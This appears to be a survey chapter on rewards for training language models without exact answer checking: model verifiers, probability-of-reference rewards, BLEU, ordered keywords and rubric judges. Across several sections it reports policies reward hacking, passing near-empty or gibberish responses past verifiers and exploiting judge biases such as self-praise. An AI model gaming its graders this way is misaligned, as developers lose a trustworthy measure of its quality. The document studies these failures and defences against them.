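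Researchers have tried three substitutes for exact matching. A second language model can check whether the response agrees with the reference. The reward can be the policy's own probability of writing the reference. For long texts, a program can measure how much of the reference reappears in the response.

### A small model as the verifier

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained a model verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Its input is the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the response. It writes out a comparison and ends with "true" or "false". The paper lists three correct answers that a rule checker rejected and this verifier accepted:

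| Reference answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|
| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |
| 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A full sentence that gives 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |

The first pair shows why the verifier needs to see the question. A newton-metre equals a joule when it measures work, as it does here, but it is also the unit of torque.

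A large model could make these comparisons without special training, but running one on every response would cost too much. Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 2.0 answer each question and compare its answer with the reference. They trained the small model to reproduce the comparison and the verdict. The questions came from websites with human-written answers. The researchers dropped those that Gemini got right in all eight attempts or in none, which left about 230,000.

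An accepted answer earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, with the deduction capped at 0.5. The long sentence about partial pressures would earn only 0.5, even though the verifier accepts it. A response with no recognizable final answer gets −0.5.

Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA. These gains reflect the new questions and the reinforcement learning as well as the verifier, so they don't show how much the verifier contributed.

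### Soft scores

Su and colleagues use a verifier that reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, then outputs only "yes" or "no", without writing any reasoning. A binary reward turns this verdict into 1 or 0. A soft reward instead uses the verifier's probability of "yes", so a doubtful match earns less than a clear one. For example, a response earns 0.7 if the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 70%.

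They first trained a policy on 40,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. They kept four responses per question and used the resulting 160,000 verdicts to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter verifier. Because the responses came from a policy in training, they included the messy formatting that a verifier must handle in practice.

For the main test, they took college exam questions from at least 48 subjects and removed the wrong options so the policy had to write its own answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three related reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows accuracy in percent. Accuracy before training was 15.0%.

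| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, binary | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B verifier, binary | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B verifier, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| 7B verifier, binary | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Both model verifiers outperformed the rule-based one under every algorithm, and the small one did about as well as the large one used to train it. The evidence for soft scores is weaker. They added 2 to 4 points under two algorithms and nothing under the third, and they changed accuracy in mathematics by less than a point. The 2026 version of the paper highlights a lead of 8.6 points over Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which matches the best result in this table, but that larger model had not trained on these exams.

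The accuracy gap between training with the rule and training with the model verifier grew with more data. When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the 7B verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. Their rule only checked whether the answer contained the reference text, so accuracy might not have fallen as soon with a better rule.

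All these scores are less certain because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also marked the final tests. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have looked like one that had learned the subjects. The grader's verdicts agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, but other researchers have since found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepts some responses that contain no answer.

### Near-empty responses that pass

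Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained an attempt to answer the question, but the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs became the same near-empty phrase.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers with ten such responses on five benchmarks. On average, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted them 67% of the time and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time. On ordinary responses, the 72-billion-parameter model agreed very well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so testing it only on ordinary responses would not have revealed the problem. These models date from 2024. Newer ones may well accept fewer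 worthless responses, but the only way to find out is to test them on such responses.

The obvious precautions gave mixed results. Asking the verifier to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the large model's false positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the large verifier's prompt cut its rate from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where the verifier often needs the question, as in the newton-metres example.

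Training on examples of the fault worked better. Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each response, which usually just announces that a solution will follow. They labelled these sentences "no", added them to the 160,000 verdicts from Su and colleagues, and fine-tuned a new 7-billion-parameter verifier on the combined set. It accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.90.

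Much of this robustness came from training on the original 160,000 verdicts. The verifier trained on those alone accepted 1.1% of the near-empty responses on average, far fewer than the 72-billion-parameter model that supplied its labels, although its worst case was 11.5%. The extra examples mainly reduced the remaining false acceptances.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the hardened verifier only on fixed responses, with no policy training against it. They also describe a study with training, in which hardening reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a fresh search found new responses that the hardened verifiers accepted 9 to 31% of the time. Hardening makes the known tricks useless, but a stronger policy may find others.

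### Rules, models and hybrids in training

The rule checkers that Huang and colleagues audited almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many right ones. This suggests a hybrid in which a model verifier checks only the responses the rule checker rejects. In their tests, the hybrid recognized about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule checker alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

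They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several verifiers. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade a sample of 1,000 responses to check whether the reward still tracked correctness. The accuracy figures are averages over six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Reward compared with GPT-4o's marks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0% | |
| Rule only | 55.0% | Stayed close |
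| Rule, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3% | Stayed close |
| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 55.6% | Diverged after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on responses that the rule had rejected. But during policy training, the policy learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted. The reward rose sharply while the scores GPT-4o gave fell steeply. The accuracy of 55.6% comes from before this collapse.

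The off-the-shelf model did not cause a collapse, but it accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time when Huang and colleagues fed them to it directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this. If they are right, a verifier that works with one policy could fail with a stronger one, and a successful training run is weak evidence that the verifier is robust. The verifier from Ma and colleagues had the best recall of any model in the static tests, at 0.86, but accepted gibberish 18% of the time.

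A third kind of model verifier did much better. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify is fine-tuned to give its verdict directly, without writing a comparison first. It accepted meaningless symbols 0.2% of the time, and in a full training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks. Huang and colleagues argue that a deceptive response can influence a verifier's written reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 72-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues tested also gave direct verdicts and was fooled most of the time. The most robust verifiers so far combine direct verdicts with fine-tuning for the task.

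Combining rules with a model helps most where rules alone miss the most. On general science questions, the hybrid's lead over rules alone grew to 3.6 points.

### The policy's own probability of the reference

The second substitute needs no verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy takes a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$, but the software stops it before it gives an answer. The software then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the probability that the policy assigns to those exact tokens, given $x$ and $z$, as the reward.

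The justification starts from exact matching. Suppose that the policy did write an answer $y$ after its reasoning, and that a checker gave it 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The average reward for that reasoning, over all the answers the policy might write, would be

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds. Every term in the sum vanishes except the one for the reference, so the average is the probability of the reference. If only one answer is right, VeriFree and exact matching therefore have the same objective.

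Suppose the reference is "thiamine" and, after some line of reasoning, the policy would answer "thiamine" 60% of the time, "vitamin B1" 30% of the time and "niacin" 10% of the time. Exact matching gives a reward of 1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples, so the updates are less noisy. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of VeriFree's updates is never higher than with exact matching.

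The same example shows the method's main weakness. "Vitamin B1" is also correct, so this reasoning deserves a reward of 0.9. The equation holds only for exact matching, so when a question has several correct answers, VeriFree has the same false negatives as exact matching.

The update has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

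The first part makes reasoning more likely in proportion to its reward. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, with the same weight. Some earlier methods gave the second part full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning concluded that 7 apples were left and the reference was 6, they would still train the policy to follow that reasoning with "6". VeriFree gives this example little weight because the reference is improbable after such reasoning.

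The probability of a whole reference shrinks as the reference gets longer. If the policy gives each token a probability of 90%, a seven-token reference has a probability of 48% and a fifty-token reference 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions whose references had fewer than seven tokens, about 61,000 questions.

They compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of Ma and colleagues' verifier. On MMLU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. For two smaller models, the two methods' scores differed by half a point or less. These are good results for a method that doesn't have to keep a second model in memory. But the main benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so they provide little evidence about how the policy words a free answer.

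To test how much using a single reference answer reduces accuracy, Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent correct answers to mathematics problems and trained on those as well. Accuracy improved only slightly, but mathematical answers have relatively few equivalent forms, so the loss could easily be larger for answers in prose.

### Averaging over tokens

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the policy's probability of the reference, but it averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. The product is too sensitive to wording, because a first token is often improbable just because the policy was about to use a synonym.

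The average has the opposite fault, because it can stay high even when the policy almost rules out the one word that matters. If the reference is "the defendant is not liable" and the policy's reasoning has concluded that the defendant is liable, the policy might give "not" a probability of 0.05 and the other four words about 0.9 each. The average would still be 0.73, while the product would be about 0.03.

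Yu and colleagues correct for some of this by subtracting the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and setting negative results to 0. If the legal sentence already scores 0.70 without reasoning, the reward for reasoning is only 0.03. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every response to a question doesn't change the advantages, so this correction affects training only when a negative result is set to 0. They also drop questions on which the rewards barely vary, using a threshold that adjusts during training.

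They trained on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and tested on four general and three mathematical benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training reward | Average of four general benchmarks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule checker | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Model verifier (*General-Reasoner*) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Probability of the whole reference (VeriFree) | 52.6 | 49.4 |
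| Average token probability (RLPR) | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR came first, but it beat an ordinary rule checker by only 1 point. The lead was 3.8 points on a Llama model and 0.7 on a Gemma model. The other comparisons are less controlled, since Ma and colleagues trained *General-Reasoner* separately and Yu and colleagues had to reproduce VeriFree. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method gets different scores in different papers because researchers use different graders for the final test.

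Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence that the reward is informative. In a comparison with human labels on general questions, RLPR's reward had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. The figures were 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule checker, though verifiers that output only yes or no produce many ties, which lower this measure.

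Averaging reduces the penalty for a correct paraphrase but doesn't remove it. If the reasoning concludes "vitamin B1" and the reference is "thiamine", any token of "thiamine" to which the policy assigns a low probability lowers the average. Two responses with equally good reasoning can therefore receive different rewards because one uses the reference's vocabulary. Over time, training pushes the policy toward that vocabulary. This does little harm if the references use standard terms, but the policy also learns any quirks in their wording.

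Probability rewards have one clear advantage over model verifiers, which is that an empty response can't pass as correct. The policy doesn't see the reference while it reasons, so an empty response earns roughly what the reference would have scored without reasoning, and RLPR subtracts that amount.

### Word overlap with a long reference

For a request such as "Compare ways for a mid-sized city to pay for a tram line", the reference may be a page long. Machine translation researchers have long scored texts against references with BLEU, which counts how many of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalizes texts that are too short. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this score as the reward for GRPO.

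Word overlap with a reference seems far too crude a measure of correctness. Suppose the reference says "Mercury has the shortest year because it orbits closest to the Sun". Replacing "shortest" with "longest" makes the sentence false but leaves 11 of its 12 words in place. "No planet circles the Sun faster" is a good answer, but it shares only "the" and "Sun" with the reference.

BLEU still worked surprisingly well. On creative writing, where a single reference should do the most harm, a Qwen2.5-7B model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 after training with a reward model, and 60.4 after supervised fine-tuning. Other overlap measures performed about as well as BLEU, and references written by language models also worked. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on general instructions, so the dispute over random rewards in mathematics doesn't seem to undermine this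 result.

Word overlap with a reference is a bad reward when a question has a definite answer. In one experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of words its response had in common with the reference. Under one algorithm, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 43.4% before this training to 41.7%, whereas training with a simple right-or-wrong rule raised it to 57.2%. A correct response can contain many words that the reference lacks, and each of them lowered the reward.

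### Ordered keywords

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, ignore most of the reference and look for the parts that carry its content. Before training, a language model reads the reference and lists the key points that a good answer must cover. For each point, it picks keywords or short phrases from the text, which together make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the response and compares their order with that in the reference. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the response. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

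$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the tram reference has one key point with the keywords "property tax", "bonds" and "state grant", in that order. A response that mentions all three in the same order scores 3/3. If it puts "bonds" first, the longest common series has two keywords and the score is 2/3. If it gives the whole list three times, the common series still has three keywords but the response has nine, so the score falls to 3/9.

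A second reward covers style. The language model writes small programs that check properties of the reference, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Each prompt has three references, and for each key point the program uses the reference that best fits the response.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini and compared their method with several alternatives. The scores are averages over five benchmarks for open-ended instructions. (One of the five uses a ten-point scale and the others use percentages, so only the order and rough size of the differences mean much.)

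| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Ordered keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The ordered-keyword reward did best at both sizes, even against supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many prompts. Fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce every word of the reference, including the roughly 85% that could have been different, while the keyword reward does not constrain those words.

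Chang and colleagues found that BLEU roughly matched a reward model and beat supervised fine-tuning, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiment it trailed both. The two groups used different benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues had little reason to tune a competitor's method, so the value of BLEU as a reward remains uncertain.

The 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 with the full method, and less when parts of it were changed or removed. When the reward was only the percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote very long responses to include as many as possible, and the score fell to 17.8. Picking keywords at random gave 27.0, and dropping the style reward gave 28.3. With the full reward, responses grew longer early in training and then leveled off, while policies trained with the reward model kept favoring long responses.

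### What similarity to one good answer measures

A reward only has to rank the policy's current responses in roughly the right order. For a weak policy, resemblance to a good reference answer can do this, because most of the policy's responses are bad in ways that also make them unlike the reference. They may miss the topic, stop halfway or repeat themselves. The untrained models in the table scored around 10, so they had many of these faults to correct.

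The ranking becomes less reliable as responses improve. A report that proposes a congestion charge and the sale of land near the stops might be better than the reference on trams, but it would score 0 on that point because it contains none of the three keywords. A report that says the city "should not issue bonds, because its state grant has expired" contains two of them, even if the grant has not expired. The program detects only whether a topic is mentioned, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the response's claims about it are true.

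Using several references should help with the first problem, but three references raised the average by only 0.4 points over one, perhaps because three model-written answers to the same prompt are too alike to add much. The quality of the source also matters. The score fell from 31.1 to 28.9 when Llama3-70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the source of both the references and the keywords.

To check whether all responses converged on the reference, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and measured their overlap with one another. The overlap was 24.0 with ordered keywords and 23.9 with the reward model, so the policy trained with ordered keywords was not noticeably more uniform. However, this only compares it with another trained policy and does not measure the variety of good answers that people might write.

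The benchmarks may also favor answers that resemble the references. Language models scored several of them, and the judge for one was GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company as the model that wrote the references. If such judges give higher scores to the style of related models, a policy trained to match that style will score well for qualities that human readers might not value. The study did not include a human evaluation that could settle this.

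### Needs, costs and blind spots

The methods add different amounts of training time, mainly because some need another model during training. The figures for the last three rows below are the extra time per training step that Jiang and colleagues measured, compared with random rewards. The hybrid's figure is the additional training time that Huang and colleagues report.

| Method | What it needs | Extra time | What it gets wrong |
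|---|---|---|---|
| Rule plus model verifier | A short reference and a second model | 25.7% | Can accept worthless responses |
| Average token probability | A reference, usually short | 6.4% | Underpays correct answers in other words |
| BLEU | A full-length reference | 0.7% | Ignores meaning and penalizes different wording |
| Ordered keywords and style | Full-length references, with keywords and style checks prepared in advance | 0.7% | Ignores what the response says about the keywords and penalizes different content |

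Preparing the keywords and style checks cost Jiang and colleagues about $21 in model fees, so money is hardly an obstacle. Good references are harder to get. A developer can buy or generate sample essays, but every method in the table then treats them as the standard.

For short answers, whether a method tends to reject good responses or accept bad ones is a better guide than how much compute it needs. A probability reward mostly withholds credit from good responses, which tends to slow learning. A model verifier recognizes more of them, but if the policy finds a response that always passes, it can ruin the whole training run. A sensible compromise is to let a rule accept what it can, pass the rest to a verifier fine-tuned to give direct verdicts, and regularly compare the rewards with those of a stronger model. For long texts, rewards based on ordered keywords have the best results so far,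 but those results come from a single research group. These rewards are most useful while the policy still writes worse than its references, because a response that improves on the reference gets no extra reward and may well get less.

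## Rubrics and model judges for open-ended answers

Similarity to a reference is a poor measure of a report that takes a different but equally good approach. A rubric is less restrictive because it lists what a good answer should do and leaves the wording open. It replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with several yes-or-no questions. A judge, a language model that scores responses, answers each question, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

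### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a training example about a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the missing bicarbonate) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Shortened to four criteria, the rubric looks like this:

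| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement with the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |

Let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge decides that the response satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be the weight. The reward is

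$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response that satisfies everything except the third criterion earns 2.3/3.0 = 0.77. GRPO can use this number like any other reward, and partial credit makes it less likely that all the responses in a group will tie. A multiple-choice question is the special case where the only criterion is that the letter matches the key.

Suppose a response calculates 780 mEq, recommends 150, explains the danger of overcorrection and calls the acidosis severe. It then advises against further blood tests, gives the wrong cause for the acidosis and adds a page about vitamins. It still earns 1.00 because it satisfies all four criteria. A careful response that starts with 100 mEq and adjusts the dose after repeated blood tests misses the second criterion and earns 0.67. The judge has applied the rubric correctly both times, but training will favor the worse answer.

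Because the weights are added up, a response that never recommends a dose, which is all the question asked for, also earns 0.67 if it satisfies the other three criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to compensate for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, and considers grouping criteria so that they count only if all of them are met. If the formula and the dose form one group worth 2.0, the response without a dose falls to 0.33. The careful response with 100 mEq also falls to 0.33, so grouping makes a badly chosen criterion more harmful.

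### The evidence for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In another, it read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall.

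The medical model's main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Compared with a judge that gave scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to this objection, because its questions have an answer key.

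In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
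| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference alone and a rubric alone each add about 8 points to the plain score, and the two together add 12. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperforms scoring against a reference, but a lead of 0.3 points is too small to support that claim. The 3.9-point gap between rubrics written with and without a reference is more convincing. What appears to be the same recipe scores 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments, so differences of about a point, such as the one between human and model rubrics, mean little. A better rubric writer can partly make up for a missing reference, since GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% without one.

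Rubrics therefore still require good reference answers, but they change how training uses those answers by picking out the parts that matter. The choice of weights seems less important. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests a similar idea on everyday requests. To write a checklist, a model looks at several responses of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scores each response on each item, and a short program helps with items such as "contains three commas". The researchers used the weighted totals to pick the better of two responses, then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward during training. They also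 trained on pairs chosen by two reward models:

| Benchmark | Original model | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format constraints) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requests) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
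| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method that improved on the original model on every benchmark, but they did best on requests that spell out what the user wants. On general requests, the Skywork reward model did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad. More surprisingly, checklist scores were worse than both reward models at picking the better response on most of RewardBench, a standard test of that ability, yet training on them improved the policy more reliably.

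This experiment does little to test whether a policy can learn to exploit the judge, because the training pairs came from the original model and did not change. The policy could not find exploits by trial and error over hundreds of steps. Even so, in early runs it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response must address the request directly and without off-topic material.

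### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge credits something that isn't in the answer or because the rubric omits something that matters. In the bicarbonate example, a judge makes the first error if it accepts "a cautious first dose" as "about 150 mEq". The missing criterion about follow-up tests is an example of the second, which a judge can't correct by applying the rubric more carefully.

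Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, the model Gunjal and colleagues used) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

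Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
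| Strong, science | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's newly earned reward was undeserved. An audit before training would not have revealed this, since only 10% of the weak judge's medical verdicts were wrong acceptances at that point. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. With the weak judge, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while they kept improving with the strong judge.

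Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied. In 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first group, whichever judge a developer uses.

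A panel of frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so the researchers also looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet such criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

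### When the rubric leaves something out

Replacing the judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the frontier panel compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

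| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The cause may be how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rewards for claim coverage had a similar effect in the factuality experiments described earlier.

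Judges without a rubric can also be wrong about medical answers. They may give too little weight to a warning that a physician would insist on, and a strong bias against long answers could have lowered their other ratings too. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and did not vary the rubrics to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. But their result weakens HealthBench scores as evidence for rubrics, because they saw the same reversal on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. A policy can improve on that benchmark and still give answers that capable judges rate worse overall.

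The obvious remedy is to add criteria for things to avoid, but these are hard to write. Gunjal and colleagues included such "pitfalls" and found that removing them made no difference, with a score of 37.2% either way. They suggest that a model can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. Wording may be another reason. In their weighted-sum version, every pitfall has a weight of +0.9, so each should describe good behavior. But the published rubric for the bicarbonate question has a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Read literally, with a positive weight, this rewards leaving the risks out. (The published rubric gives it a negative weight, which would make sense.)

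A rubric can also repeat a mistake in the question. A chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset asks partly how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", could affect the solubility of substances in different solvents. One of the rubric's important criteria is that the answer explains this effect. A policy therefore earns credit for explaining a word that doesn't exist and may lose that credit if it points out the mistake.

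Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less damage. The damage from leaving criteria out, however, depends on which ones are missing and how long the policy trains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't specialize in one fixed list. This can make a list harder to exploit, but it doesn't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

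### How a policy discovers a judge's biases

Judges also have preferences that no rubric mentions, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. These are hard to study because a real judge has many at once and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the biases themselves. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature:

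$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers tracked the two parts separately, so they could date the start of the hacking. They tried four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and it exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases.

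| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses early in training. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. A feature that tends to occur in good responses becomes more common as they do, so the policy soon encounters the bonus, as with the keywords in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. There were only six runs, but hacking began in the same order when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.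 The policy did not exploit blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there, though it might have done so with longer training.

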